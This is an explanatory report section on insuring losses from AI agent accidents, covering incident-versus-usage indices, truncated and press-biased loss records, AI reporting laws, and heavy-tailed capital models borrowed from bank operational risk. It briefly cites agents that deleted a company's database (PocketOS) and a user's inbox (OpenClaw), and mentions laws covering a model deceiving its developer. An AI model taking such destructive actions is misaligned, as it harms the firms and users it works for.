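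The usage index combines five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across providers, and business spending on access to AI models. AIUC scaled each series to its 2023 value, where one existed, and averaged them, counting business spending twice because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. AIUC repeated the calculation without each of the nine series in turn, and then without each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants. When AIUC dropped one series, the ratio fell to between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. It rose sharply only when AIUC dropped both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left company disclosures as the only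 incident data, with hardly any for 2023.

The 44 variants all reuse the same nine series, so they provide weaker support than 44 independent estimates would. AIUC's comparisons of individual series show how much the size of the fall depends on what goes into the ratio.

| Incidents | Usage | Ratio in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All four series | All five series | 19.6% of 2023 level |
| AI Incident Database | Business spending | 8.7% of 2023 level |
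| Lawsuits | Business spending | 12.1% of 2023 level |
| OpenAI disclosures | ChatGPT messages | 87.5% of 2024 level |

Only the last comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company. It covers a single year, in which OpenAI's disclosures grew 5.1 times and messages 5.8 times. It is also hard to interpret, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

AIUC acknowledges these problems. The incident index mixes actual harms with blocked attempts and allegations that no court has decided. Most of the incidents involve consumers, while the report is mainly about businesses that use agents. Three annual figures are too few to establish a statistical trend, and several series have no data for 2023.

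A bias distorts a comparison of growth rates only if it changes over time. AIUC suspects that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents, which would exaggerate the fall. To explain the whole fall, the share of incidents captured by the whole index would have to drop by about 80% in two years. That seems a lot, so some decline in recorded trouble per unit of AI use is plausible. The decline may not apply to agents that delete databases or misdirect payments, since the index includes few such accidents. AIUC sells AI insurance and benefits if other insurers come to see AI as insurable, though the same report warns that the worst losses are getting larger.

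### Why total losses can still rise

With λ = rE, the expected annual loss is rE × E[X]. A fall in r reduces this loss only if exposure and severity don't grow enough to offset it. In AIUC's figures, the rate fell by about 80%, but usage grew to 19.26 times its earlier level, so the incident index almost quadrupled. The rate would have had to fall by about 95% to keep the number of incidents level.

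Mengesha and colleagues would classify this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per unit as "Mitigating". The label helps a regulator judge whether safeguards are working, but an insurer needs to know the total losses because it has to pay them.

Suppose the running example's portfolio changed in line with AIUC's indices. The 100 annual losses would become 377, and at $30,000 each the expected total would rise from $3 million to about $11.3 million. An insurer that still charged $3,000 per firm would collect about a quarter of that. An insurer that charged per run at the 2023 rate would collect about $58 million, roughly five times too much, and would probably lose customers to a competitor with newer data. If the average loss also doubled, the expected total would be about $22.6 million.

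Whether severity is rising is harder to establish. AIUC's report contrasts a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit by an American solar company. The company blamed false claims in Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. But the largest known loss tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even when the severity distribution stays the same. Under the Pareto pattern with α = 1.5, a year with 3.77 times as many losses would typically have a largest loss about 2.4 times as big.

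## What if only large or newsworthy incidents are recorded?

Incident records leave out most small accidents, so they tend to understate the frequency of accidents and overstate their average cost. These errors partly cancel in an estimate of total losses, so correcting only one can make the estimate worse than correcting neither. Researchers developed corrections for the same problem in banks' internal loss records. The corrections work best when the minimum size for recording a loss is known and only a modest share of losses is missing, but public records of agent accidents meet neither condition.

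### Losses below a threshold

A data set is left-truncated if it omits every loss below some threshold H and doesn't record how many there were. If it records the number of smaller losses but not their sizes, it is censored. An insurer's claims file can be truncated at the deductible, because customers have little reason to report losses that the policy won't cover. It can also be censored at the policy limit. If the limit is $500,000, for example, the insurer may know that a loss exceeded that amount but not by how much.

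Thresholds for recording bank losses vary widely. According to *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007), the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, asked banks in 2002 for individual losses above €10,000, and 89 banks supplied 47,269 of them. The committee's current capital standard uses €20,000. Horbenko and colleagues give thresholds of €20,000 for ORX, a database that banks share, and $1 million for Algo OpData, a commercial database.

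The standard correction has two steps, which Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk Estimates*, set out for banks. Let f(x) be the density of all losses and F(H) the share of them below the threshold. The recorded losses then have the density

f(x) / (1 − F(H)) for x above H.

The analyst chooses a family of distributions and finds the parameters that make the recorded losses most probable under this formula. This is the method of maximum likelihood. The second step scales up the frequency to include the missing losses:

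λ = λ_observed / (1 − F(H)).

Suppose losses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median loss of $10,000 and a standard deviation of 2 for the natural logarithm. Only 12.5% of losses then exceed $100,000. If only those losses are recorded, 10 recorded losses a year imply about 80 in total.

The recorded losses average about $475,000, while the average of all losses is $74,000. Multiplying each average by its frequency gives $4.7 million a year for the recorded losses and $5.9 million for all of them, so the missing 70 losses account for a fifth of the cost. But an analyst who corrects the frequency to 80 and keeps the recorded average of $475,000 gets $38 million, more than six times the true figure.

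The result is different for rare large losses. Luo and colleagues give formulas for what happens when someone fits an ordinary lognormal to truncated data as if nothing were missing. With enough data to remove sampling error, the formulas give the following results for this example.

| Measure | All losses | Uncorrected lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per year | 80 | 10 |
| Median loss | $10,000 | $270,000 |
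| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 2 | 0.85 |
| Expected annual total | $5.9 million | $3.9 million |
| 1-in-100-year loss | $15 million | $3.8 million |

The uncorrected fit overstates the typical loss and understates the spread, because the cut-off removes the smallest losses. Its estimate of the 1-in-100-year loss is a quarter of the true value. Luo and colleagues found that an uncorrected model also understated the 99.9% quantile used to set banks' capital. The shortfall was up to about 35% when the log standard deviation was 1, and more than half when it was 2 and the bank recorded at least ten losses a year.

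Another shortcut is to fit a lognormal that starts at the threshold instead of at zero. This usually overstated the quantile, by as much as a factor of two when the log standard deviation was 1, but the error was mostly within 10% when the log standard deviation was 2. An insurer still can't rely on this shortcut to be cautious. When Luo and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about the parameters in an example with 62 recorded losses, both shortcuts gave less capital than the corrected model, because ignoring the missing losses made the parameters look more certain than they were.

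Some modellers ignore the threshold on the grounds that rare, heavy-tailed losses determine capital anyway. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) replies that they should at least estimate the effect before relying on this. The argument is sound for a pure Pareto distribution. If P(X > x) = (m/x)^α above some minimum m, then for losses above a higher threshold H,

P(X > x, given X > H) = (H/x)^α.

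The minimum no longer appears in the formula, and α is unchanged. An insurer that covers only losses above $100,000 could therefore estimate the tail from the recorded losses alone.

The number of smaller losses would still be unknown. With α = 1.5 and a minimum of $10,000, ten recorded losses above $100,000 imply 316 above $10,000. In the lognormal example, the same ten losses imply only 40. The corrected frequency therefore depends heavily on how the analyst assumes losses are distributed below the recording threshold, where there are no data.

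### Why corrected fits are unstable

Even with the right family of distributions, the share of losses that go unrecorded is hard to estimate. Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2021), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, simulated 2,000 loss histories, each with 14 years of losses averaging 100 a year. They hid the losses below a threshold and estimated the hidden share, first from the visible losses alone and then from the visible losses and the number of hidden ones.

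| True hidden share | Average estimate without the count (standard deviation) | Average estimate with the count (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.7% (1.6 points) | 2.5% (0.4 points) |
| 10% | 20.6% (23.4 points) | 10.0% (0.8 points) |
| 20% | 39.8% (28.7 points) | 20.0% (1.1 points) |

When 20% of losses were hidden, both methods produced an answer in only 860 of the 2,000 histories, and the table covers only those. Each history had more than a thousand visible losses, far more than anyone has for agents.

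Quite different distributions look alike above a high threshold. A lognormal with a tiny median and a wide spread can fit the recorded losses about as well as one with a larger median and a narrower spread, but it implies far more unrecorded losses. *Estimation of Truncated Data Samples in Operational Risk Modeling* (Ergashev, Pavlikov and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case where the likelihood keeps rising as the parameters move and never reaches a maximum.

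Researchers have proposed rules for excluding such fits. Luo and colleagues consider fitting impractical when more than 60% of losses are missing. Hadley and colleagues discard any fit that puts more than half of the losses below the threshold. Both rules are sensible for a bank with a low threshold, but in the lognormal example 87.5% of losses are missing, so the second rule would reject the correct fit.

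Corrected fits also tend to overestimate capital on average. Opdyke and Cavallo, in *Estimating operational risk capital*, trace this to how parameter errors carry over into high quantiles. In the running example with the Pareto pattern, the 1-in-100-year loss is $4.6 million when 1/α is 0.67. If an analyst's estimate of 1/α is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low, the calculated loss is either $11.7 million or $1.8 million. These average $6.8 million, even though the estimates of 1/α are right on average. According to Opdyke and Cavallo, the bias is larger for heavier tails, and fitting truncated distributions makes it considerably worse. They recommend estimators that limit the influence of individual losses. Zhou, Durfee and Fabozzi (2016) also list upward bias, wide uncertainty and sensitivity to small departures from the model among the known problems of truncated fits.

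An insurer with few recorded losses will probably hold too little capital if it ignores the recording threshold. Correcting for the threshold may produce a capital estimate that is far too high, or no estimate at all.

### Thresholds that move

A fixed threshold is itself a simplification. Shevchenko and Temnov (2009), in *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold*, point out that a bank may change its reporting policy, and that adjusting old losses for inflation raises their threshold too. If a bank records n₁, n₂ and so on in successive years, with thresholds H₁, H₂ and so on, the estimated annual frequency is

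λ = (n₁ + n₂ + …) / [(1 − F(H₁)) + (1 − F(H₂)) + …].

In the lognormal example, suppose the threshold falls from $100,000 to $50,000 in the second year. The bank would expect to record 10 losses in the first year and 17 in the second. Dividing the total of 27 by the sum of the visible shares, 12.5% and 21%, gives about 80 losses a year, which matches the true rate. Someone who didn't know the threshold had changed would think accidents had risen 70%.

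When several companies contribute to a loss database, each may use a different threshold for recording a loss. Baud, Frachot and Roncalli, in *How to avoid overestimating capital charges for op risk*, call the pooling of internal and external data a central issue in setting capital for operational risk. An insurer that combined its own claims with public reports of agent accidents would also be mixing data with different thresholds, and it would not know the threshold for the public reports.

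Shevchenko and Temnov note that if the reporting threshold changes in an unknown way while the frequency is also changing, it may be impossible to tell the two changes apart. They doubted that this case mattered much in practice, which seems fair for banks with written reporting policies. It is probably the normal case for AI incidents, because no policy sets how large an incident must be before journalists report it. That size could fall as AI gets more attention, then rise later as agent accidents become familiar.

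### Selection by newsworthiness

Larger losses are usually more likely to make the news, but press coverage has no sharp cut-off, so a $50,000 accident may be reported when a $5 million one is not. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) modelled this relationship between loss size and reporting for two commercial databases of bank losses above $1 million, which vendors compiled from news reports, court filings and company filings.

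They gave each loss its own unobserved truncation point, drawn at random, and assumed that the loss becomes public only if it exceeds that point. If G(x) is the probability that the truncation point lies below x, then G(x) is also the chance that a loss of size x becomes public. The density of the public losses is proportional to

f(x)G(x).

A sharp threshold is the special case in which G jumps from 0 to 1 at H. The researchers found significant reporting bias in the public losses, which had made the risk look larger than it was. Correcting for this bias significantly reduced their estimate of the capital banks needed.

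If losses have a Pareto tail with index α, the density of all losses falls as x^(−α−1), where x is the size of the loss. If the chance that a loss becomes public grows as x^b, the density of public losses falls as x^(−(α−b)−1). Their tail index is therefore α − b, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the index returns to α once losses are so large that all of them become public.

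The running example has 100 losses a year above $10,000, with α = 1.5. Suppose the chance that a loss becomes public grows with the square root of its size (b = 0.5). If 1% of $10,000 losses become public, then 10% of $1 million losses do, as does every loss of $100 million or more. Only about 1.5 losses a year become public. About one in 100 of these exceeds $1 million, compared with one in 1,000 of all losses. Below $100 million, the public losses have a tail index of 1, which would imply an infinite mean if extrapolated. An analyst using only public losses could therefore conclude that agent accidents are uninsurable, even though the true average loss is $30,000.

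The final estimate can be too high or too low, depending on which frequency the analyst combines with the index of 1. If the analyst learns from another source that there are really 100 losses a year and uses that count, the 1-in-100-year loss comes to $100 million instead of $4.6 million. Using the public count of 1.5 a year gives $1.5 million, which is too low. As with a sharp threshold, the frequency and the severity have to describe the same set of losses.

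If the recorded losses follow a clean power law, only α − b can be estimated from them, however much data there is. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues therefore had to assume a form for the underlying losses. An insurer could do better by checking which of its own claims the press had reported. If the press had reported 2% of claims around $50,000 and 6% of those around $500,000, b would be about 0.5. This estimate would require a good number of claims in each size range, and it might not hold for uninsured firms.

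### Losses that stay secret

Selection can also favor small losses, because a firm has more reason to keep quiet about a large one. Disclosure may frighten customers or invite lawsuits, and the firm may settle with the people it harmed on condition that they say nothing. If the chance of publicity falls as losses grow, b is negative and the observed tail is too light. With α = 1.5 and b = −0.5, for example, the public losses would have an index of 2.

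The model of de Fontnouvelle and colleagues can't represent this because it assumes that a loss's truncation point is independent of its size, so G can only stay level or rise as losses grow. That assumption is reasonable for losses that a listed bank must eventually explain to its shareholders, but less so for a private company whose agent has corrupted its accounts.

In their data, business disruption and system failure, the category of bank loss closest to a deleted database, was among the types with the fewest public losses. The researchers suggest that such losses may be rare, but also that firms may seldom disclose them, that firms may disclose the event without the amount, or that the losses may be recorded under another type. All of these explanations are also possible for agent accidents.

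Silent failures can go unrecorded even when the losses are large. An agent that slightly underprices every order could cost a firm as much over a year as a deleted database, without anyone noticing. The chance that an accident is recorded therefore depends on its type as well as its size, so correcting for size alone won't recover the missing accidents of a type that is rarely recorded.

Publicity also depends on who is involved. The PocketOS deletion became well known largely because the company's founder described it in public, and the inbox that OpenClaw deleted belonged to a director at Meta's AI laboratory. A bank that suffered either accident might have told nobody. It is therefore unclear whether public records make the tail of agent losses look too heavy or too light. The evidence from banks suggests too heavy, at least for losses that firms can't easily hide, but no comparable study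 of agent accidents exists.

### What reporting laws would add

With a legal duty to report, a written rule can determine which incidents are recorded, instead of a journalist's judgement. Three recent laws impose such a duty on AI companies, though none was designed to collect data for insurers.

| Law | Who must report | Main triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
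| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding ones | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by its model |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of large frontier models | Critical safety incidents, broadly on California's pattern |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before then.

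The PocketOS accident would probably not have triggered any of these duties. Nobody was hurt, a coding agent at a software company is not normally a high-risk system under EU law, and the damage was far from catastrophic. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The other triggers in the table mostly concern the kind of harm and have no minimum cost, so a report could describe a serious accident without giving insurers a loss figure.

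Even complete reporting above $1 billion would yield very little data. If a million agent accidents a year exceeded $10,000 across the whole economy, and their losses followed the Pareto pattern with α = 1.5, one would exceed $1 billion about every 32 years. A regulator could learn a lot from investigating that accident, but nobody could fit a distribution to it. The EU's triggers are lower and might produce many more reports, but "serious harm to property" has no fixed sum, so the H in the correction would be unknown and might differ between countries. A severity fit also needs the individual amounts, whereas California's law provides for annual summaries with anonymised, aggregated information.

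AIUC's report proposes adding mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modelled on the US securities regulator's rules for cyber incidents. Those rules apply to listed companies and cover incidents that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A $5 million loss could be material for a small company but not for a large one, so the threshold would vary from firm to firm. The report also proposes a voluntary, anonymous database at the American standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's aviation safety database. It could collect small accidents and near misses that no law covers, but nobody would know what share of firms' accidents it contained.

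Insurers could get more useful data through their own contracts. Hadley and colleagues recommend that banks count the losses below their threshold even if they don't record the amounts, which turns truncated data into censored data. An insurer of AI agents could ask customers for the cost of every accident above $100,000 and a count of the rest. In the lognormal example, it would then know how many smaller losses there were each year (70, if customers noticed them all) instead of inferring the number from the ten larger ones.

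## Why can one event outweigh all the others?

When losses are heavy-tailed, a very expensive year is nearly always the result of a single event. Actuaries describe the extreme case as "one loss causes ruin". The British bank Barings went bankrupt in 1995 after a single trader in Singapore hid losses of £625 million. If agent accidents are heavy-tailed, the capital an insurer needs depends much more on the chance of one enormous accident than on the number of ordinary ones.

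### One large loss or many moderate ones

Two losses can add up to more than $400,000 because one of them exceeds $400,000 or because both are fairly large. In the running example's Pareto pattern with α = 1.5, the chance that at least one of two losses exceeds $400,000 is about 63 times the chance that both exceed $200,000. In the exponential pattern, the two chances are nearly equal. If the thresholds rise to $4 million and $2 million, the ratio rises to about 2,000 in the Pareto pattern and stays the same in the exponential one.

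A severity distribution is subexponential if, for any fixed number of losses n,

P(X₁ + … + X_n > x) ≈ n × P(X > x)

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as x grows. The right-hand side is also roughly the chance that the largest of the n losses exceeds x. A sum of subexponential losses therefore exceeds a very large amount about as often as its largest term does. Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013), in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, call this the "big jump" and note that a distribution has the property for every n if it has it for n = 2. The Pareto and lognormal distributions both qualify.

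When losses follow an exponential distribution, a very large total from two losses usually comes from two moderate losses rather than one huge one. Two independent exponential losses with mean θ add up to more than x with probability (1 + x/θ)e^(−x/θ). For large x, the probability that either loss alone exceeds x is about 2 × P(X > x), or 2e^(−x/θ). The ratio of the first probability to the second is (1 + x/θ)/2, which grows without limit as x increases, because there are many ways to split a large total between two moderate losses.

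Bad years therefore look different in the two patterns. In the exponential pattern, the 99.9% quantile of total annual losses is $4.2 million. A year at that level typically has about 126 losses averaging $33,000, and the largest is only about 3% of the total. In the Pareto pattern, the quantile is about $24.5 million, and one loss typically accounts for $21.5 million of it.

The same difference appears within a single accident. Suppose an insurer knows only that a loss has passed $1 million. The expected final cost is about $1.02 million under the exponential pattern and $3 million under the Pareto pattern with α = 1.5. If the loss passes $10 million, the expected final cost under the Pareto pattern rises to $30 million.

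### The single-loss approximation

If one loss makes up most of the total in a very bad year, an insurer can estimate a high quantile of the annual total from the severity distribution, without simulation. Böcker and Klüppelberg derived the formula for banks in *Operational VaR* (2005). They call the quantile the value at risk, VaR_q(S), where q is the probability that the annual total S stays at or below it.

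The derivation starts with a year that has exactly n losses. For large x, the subexponential property gives P(S > x) ≈ n × P(X > x). The number of losses actually varies, so the next step weights each possible n by its probability. Since the average of n is λ,

P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x).

This step requires that years with enormous numbers of losses be sufficiently rare, which holds for both the Poisson and the negative binomial distribution. Let F(x) be the share of losses at or below x. At the quantile, the chance of a larger annual total is 1 − q, so

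λ × (1 − F(x)) ≈ 1 − q.

Solving for x gives the single-loss approximation:

VaR_q(S) ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − q)/λ),

where F⁻¹(p) is the size that a share p of losses stays at or below. With 100 losses a year and q = 99.9%, the formula calls for the loss that only one in 100,000 exceeds. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m, it becomes

VaR_q(S) ≈ m × (λ / (1 − q))^(1/α).

In the running example with α = 1.5, this is $10,000 × 100,000^(1/1.5), or about $21.5 million.

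The formula uses only the average number of losses, so clustering in the count has little effect on extreme quantiles when severity is heavy-tailed. Replacing a Poisson count with a negative binomial one (φ = 0.25) raises the 99.9% quantile from about $4.2 million to about $10 million in the exponential pattern, but only from about $24.5 million to $25.3 million in the Pareto pattern. This matches a result that Del Moral and colleagues cite for light tails, in which the count or the severity, whichever has the heavier tail, determines the tail of the total. The calculation still assumes that loss sizes are independent, which may not hold when one fault hits many firms.

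In the formula, frequency and severity also affect capital differently. Halving either the number of accidents or the cost of each halves the expected annual loss. With α = 1.5, however, halving the number reduces the 99.9% quantile by only 37%, while halving every cost reduces it by 50%. An undo period that makes each mistaken deletion half as costly would therefore save more capital than a confirmation step that prevents half of the deletions, provided that it also halves the largest losses. But it may do nothing for those losses, which could come from deletions that nobody notices for a month.

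Lengthening the time period has the same effect as raising the frequency. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that the quantile over t years is about t^(1/α) times the one-year quantile. With α = 1.5, the ten-year quantile is 4.6 times the one-year quantile. The square-root rule that financial firms often use would give only 3.2 times.

### Corrections, and where they fail

The single-loss approximation leaves out every loss except the largest. Böcker and Sprittulla, in *Operational VAR* (2006), refined it for severities with a finite mean. The refined formula adds the average cost of the other losses:

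VaR_q(S) ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − q)/λ) + (λ − 1) × E[X].

In the running example, the other 99 losses add about $3 million, which raises the estimate from $21.5 million to $24.5 million. The uncorrected figure was therefore about 12% too low. The error can be much larger in other circumstances:

| Change to the example with α = 1.5 | Uncorrected estimate | With mean correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.5 million | $24.5 million |
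| 10,000 losses a year instead of 100 | $464 million | $764 million |
| 90% quantile instead of 99.9% | $1 million | $4 million |

With 10,000 losses a year, the ordinary losses alone average $300 million, so ignoring them is a serious mistake. At the 90% quantile, the uncorrected estimate is below even the $3 million expected for an average year, because a one-in-ten bad year is not extreme enough for a single loss to dominate.

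Moderate tails cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 losses a year follow a lognormal distribution with a median of $10,000 and a standard deviation of 1 for the natural logarithm. The distribution is subexponential, but the uncorrected estimate of the 99.9% quantile is about $0.7 million, less than half of the expected annual total of $1.6 million. A subexponential distribution guarantees that one loss eventually dominates as totals grow, but this may not yet happen at the quantile an insurer needs.

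Peters and colleagues compared the formulas with simulations. For lognormal losses, accuracy depended heavily on the spread of the distribution. Corrected estimates performed poorly below the 95% quantile but were usually more accurate than uncorrected ones above it. For inverse Gaussian losses, neither kind was close enough to the simulated values, which is unsurprising because the tail of that distribution eventually falls about as fast as an exponential one.

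The mean correction has a different weakness when tails are very heavy, because both the mean and the correction grow without limit as α falls towards 1. *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (Opdyke, 2017) gives two examples with α of about 1.005 and 25 losses a year. For a version of the Pareto distribution, the corrected formula gave a 99.9% quantile of $289 million, against about $241 million in a simulation of a billion years. For a log-gamma distribution, it gave $40 billion against about $23 million. Opdyke acknowledges that such cases are uncommon, but if a bank repeats the calculation on thousands of simulated data sets, a single one can ruin its average. His remedy is to interpolate across the values of α near 1.

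Higher-order formulas avoid the problem more naturally. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (Hernández, Tejero and colleagues, 2012) starts from the quantile of the year's largest loss and adds the expected sum of the other losses, given that none of them is larger. This correction uses the mean of a truncated distribution, and that mean is always finite. In the running example with α = 1.01, the ordinary mean correction adds $100 million to an estimate of $892 million, while the truncated version adds only about $11 million.

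Further terms allow for the variance and skewness of the remaining losses. Hernández and colleagues found that three such terms were accurate enough to estimate quantiles between 99% and 99.9% for the distributions common in finance and insurance. Adding more terms eventually made the estimates worse, and accuracy also fell as the number of losses grew. An insurer with a fast computer can check any of these formulas by simulation, but the formulas are still useful because they show which inputs determine the answer.

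### How much depends on the tail index

No formula helps much if the tail index is wrong. The running example uses α = 1.5, but 1.2 or 1.1 would be just as plausible for a risk with so little history. The table changes only α, with 100 losses a year and the $10,000 minimum as before.

| Measure | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual total | $3 million | $6 million | $11 million |
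| Most likely size of the year's largest loss | $153,000 | $280,000 | $366,000 |
| 99.9% quantile of the annual total, uncorrected | $21.5 million | $147 million | $351 million |
| The same, with mean correction | $24.5 million | $153 million | $362 million |

The second row shows the most probable value of the largest loss in a year, calculated with a formula from Böcker and Klüppelberg. This value rises by a factor of only 2.4 across the table, while the 99.9% quantile rises by a factor of about 15. An insurer whose worst agent accident last year cost $250,000 could not tell from that loss whether it needed $25 million or $350 million of capital.

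The expected annual total also becomes harder to observe as α falls. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m, the share of the expected loss that comes from events larger than x is

(m / x)^(α − 1).

With α = 1.2, a quarter of the expected loss comes from events above $10 million. These happen about once in 40 years and cost $60 million on average, so they add about $1.5 million to the expected annual loss. With α = 1.1, events above $10 million happen about once in 20 years and make up half of the expected loss. With α = 1.5, they make up only 3% of it.

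If α were 1.2, ten years of claims would therefore usually lead an insurer to underestimate its average annual losses. There is a 78% chance that the decade would contain no loss above $10 million. In a typical decade, the insurer's roughly 1,000 claims would total about $4.7 million a year, compared with a true average of $6 million. About five decades in six would fall below the true average, and the rest would exceed it by enough to make up the difference, often with one loss larger than all the others combined.

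The average over all possible decades is exactly right, so this is not a bias in the usual statistical sense. But an insurer has only one decade of data, and if it sets its premium from a typical decade, it will look profitable for years while charging about a fifth too little. Competition could make this worse, since the insurers with the luckiest records would see the least reason to raise their prices.

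### When the mean is infinite

When the tail index α is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite and no premium can cover it. Some fits to real losses give values this low. Moscadelli estimated α at roughly 0.7 to 1.7 for bank losses from 2001 collected by the Basel Committee, according to Böcker and Klüppelberg. Horbenko and colleagues report evidence that the losses of individual banks have a finite mean but an infinite variance, while losses pooled from many banks may have an infinite mean.

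Any actual set of losses has a finite average, but if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, that average never settles on a fixed value. For α below 1, the largest loss grows faster than the number of losses, so the average keeps rising as more data arrive. With α = 0.8, ten times as many losses make the typical average about 78% higher. An insurer that saw its average claim rise this way might blame inflation or more careless customers, although the risk had not changed.

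The Lévy distribution, which has a tail index of 0.5, gives an exact example. Hernández and colleagues use it as a test case because the sum of N independent Lévy losses has the same distribution as a single loss multiplied by N². Dividing that sum by N shows that the average of 1,000 losses has the same distribution as a single loss multiplied by 1,000. Collecting more data therefore makes the average larger but no more precise.

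Pooling risks also stops working when α is below 1. Insurance normally depends on large portfolios needing less capital per customer than small ones. Under the single-loss approximation, doubling the number of independent losses multiplies the 99.9% quantile by 2^(1/α). This factor is 1.6 when α is 1.5, but 2.4 when α is 0.8. The example portfolio with α = 0.8 would have a 99.9% quantile of about $17.8 billion. Two insurers with such portfolios would need a total of $35.6 billion if they stayed separate and about $42 billion if they merged, so by this measure the merger would increase their risk.

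*Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines models of this kind in banking. LDA stands for "loss distribution approach". An insurer could not act on a capital requirement of $17.8 billion for 1,000 firms whose typical accident costs less than $25,000. Such a figure could mean that the risk is uninsurable, or that the model extends a power law to losses far larger than any that could happen.

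### What a cap changes

Real losses are bounded, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and an insurer pays no more than the policy limit. Any upper bound makes the mean finite, whatever the value of α, but the expected loss may then depend largely on where the bound lies.

Suppose that each loss in the running example stops at a cap c, so that anything larger costs exactly c. For α other than 1, the average loss is then

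E[min(X, c)] = m × [α − (c/m)^(1 − α)] / (α − 1),

and at α = 1 it is m × (1 + ln(c/m)). Multiplying by 100 losses a year gives the following expected annual totals.

| Cap on each loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.9 million | $4.7 million | $7.9 million | $15.9 million |
| $100 million | $3.0 million | $5.2 million | $10.2 million | $27.5 million |
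| $1 billion | $3.0 million | $5.5 million | $12.5 million | $46.0 million |
| $10 billion | $3.0 million | $5.7 million | $14.8 million | $75.2 million |
| None | $3.0 million | $6.0 million | infinite | infinite |

With α = 1.5, raising the cap hardly changes the expected loss. With α = 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds $2.3 million to the expected loss, and with α = 0.8, each tenfold increase raises it by between 60% and 75%.

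The contract caps an insurer's payments, so the insurer can calculate a finite expected cost for each policy even if it suspects that α is below 1. Low limits, like those on today's specialist agent policies, are a sensible response to an unknown tail, but they leave any loss above the limit with the customer, or with people whom the customer can't afford to compensate.

The bound is much harder to set for the whole loss, because a firm's assets limit what it can pay but not the harm its agent can do to others. A regulator might choose $1 billion because no known agent accident has come near it, or $10 billion because a failure at a large bank or cloud provider could plausibly cost that much. With α = 0.8, choosing the higher bound would by itself raise the expected annual loss from $46 million to $75 million. Claims data would offer little help with the choice, because a loss would reach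 even the $1 billion bound only about once a century.

The cap affects capital even more. With α = 0.8, a $1 billion cap reduces the 99.9% quantile of the annual total from about $17.8 billion to slightly more than $1 billion, so nearly the whole figure comes from the modeller's choice of cap. With α = 1.2, the same cap would leave the quantile at about $150 million, because a single loss large enough to reach the cap is too rare to affect it.

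## How far do fitted tails disagree when losses are few?

Two reasonable curves fitted to the same few dozen losses can give estimates of a rare loss that differ by a factor of 20 or more. The calculations so far used a known tail index α, but an insurer has to estimate it from past losses, and few of those come from the tail. Banks worked on this problem for over a decade, with far more data than anyone has on agent accidents. Their estimates remained unstable, and regulators eventually replaced the models with a simple formula.

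### Fitting a tail

The usual procedure sets aside the ordinary losses and fits a curve only to those above a high threshold u. Its justification is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which Horbenko and colleagues apply to bank losses. The theorem covers any distribution whose largest values, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable pattern as the sample grows. Nearly all the distributions that insurers use qualify. If u is high enough, the amount by which a loss exceeds it approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

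P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail index α is 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential. For the Pareto pattern in the running example, the formula is exact at every threshold u, with β = u/α. For most other distributions, it becomes accurate only as u rises, and the theorem doesn't include a rule for how high u must be.

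An analyst therefore picks a threshold, finds the ξ and β that make the excesses most probable, and repeats this at many other thresholds. A range over which the estimate of ξ barely moves suggests that the approximation has started to hold. To get the chance that any loss exceeds a large amount x, the analyst multiplies the fitted curve by the share of losses above the threshold:

P(X > x) ≈ (n_u / n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

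where n is the number of losses and n_u the number above u. The single-loss approximation then turns this into a quantile of the annual total.

Raising the threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer losses to fit. Ten years of the running portfolio would produce about 1,000 losses, so the largest 5% would be only 50 losses. A lower threshold would give the analyst more data, but the data would mostly describe the ordinary losses that the procedure was meant to exclude.

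If the tail is a pure power law, a simpler method needs no β. For n losses above u, the Hill estimator of the tail index is

α̂ = n / [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(X_n/u)].

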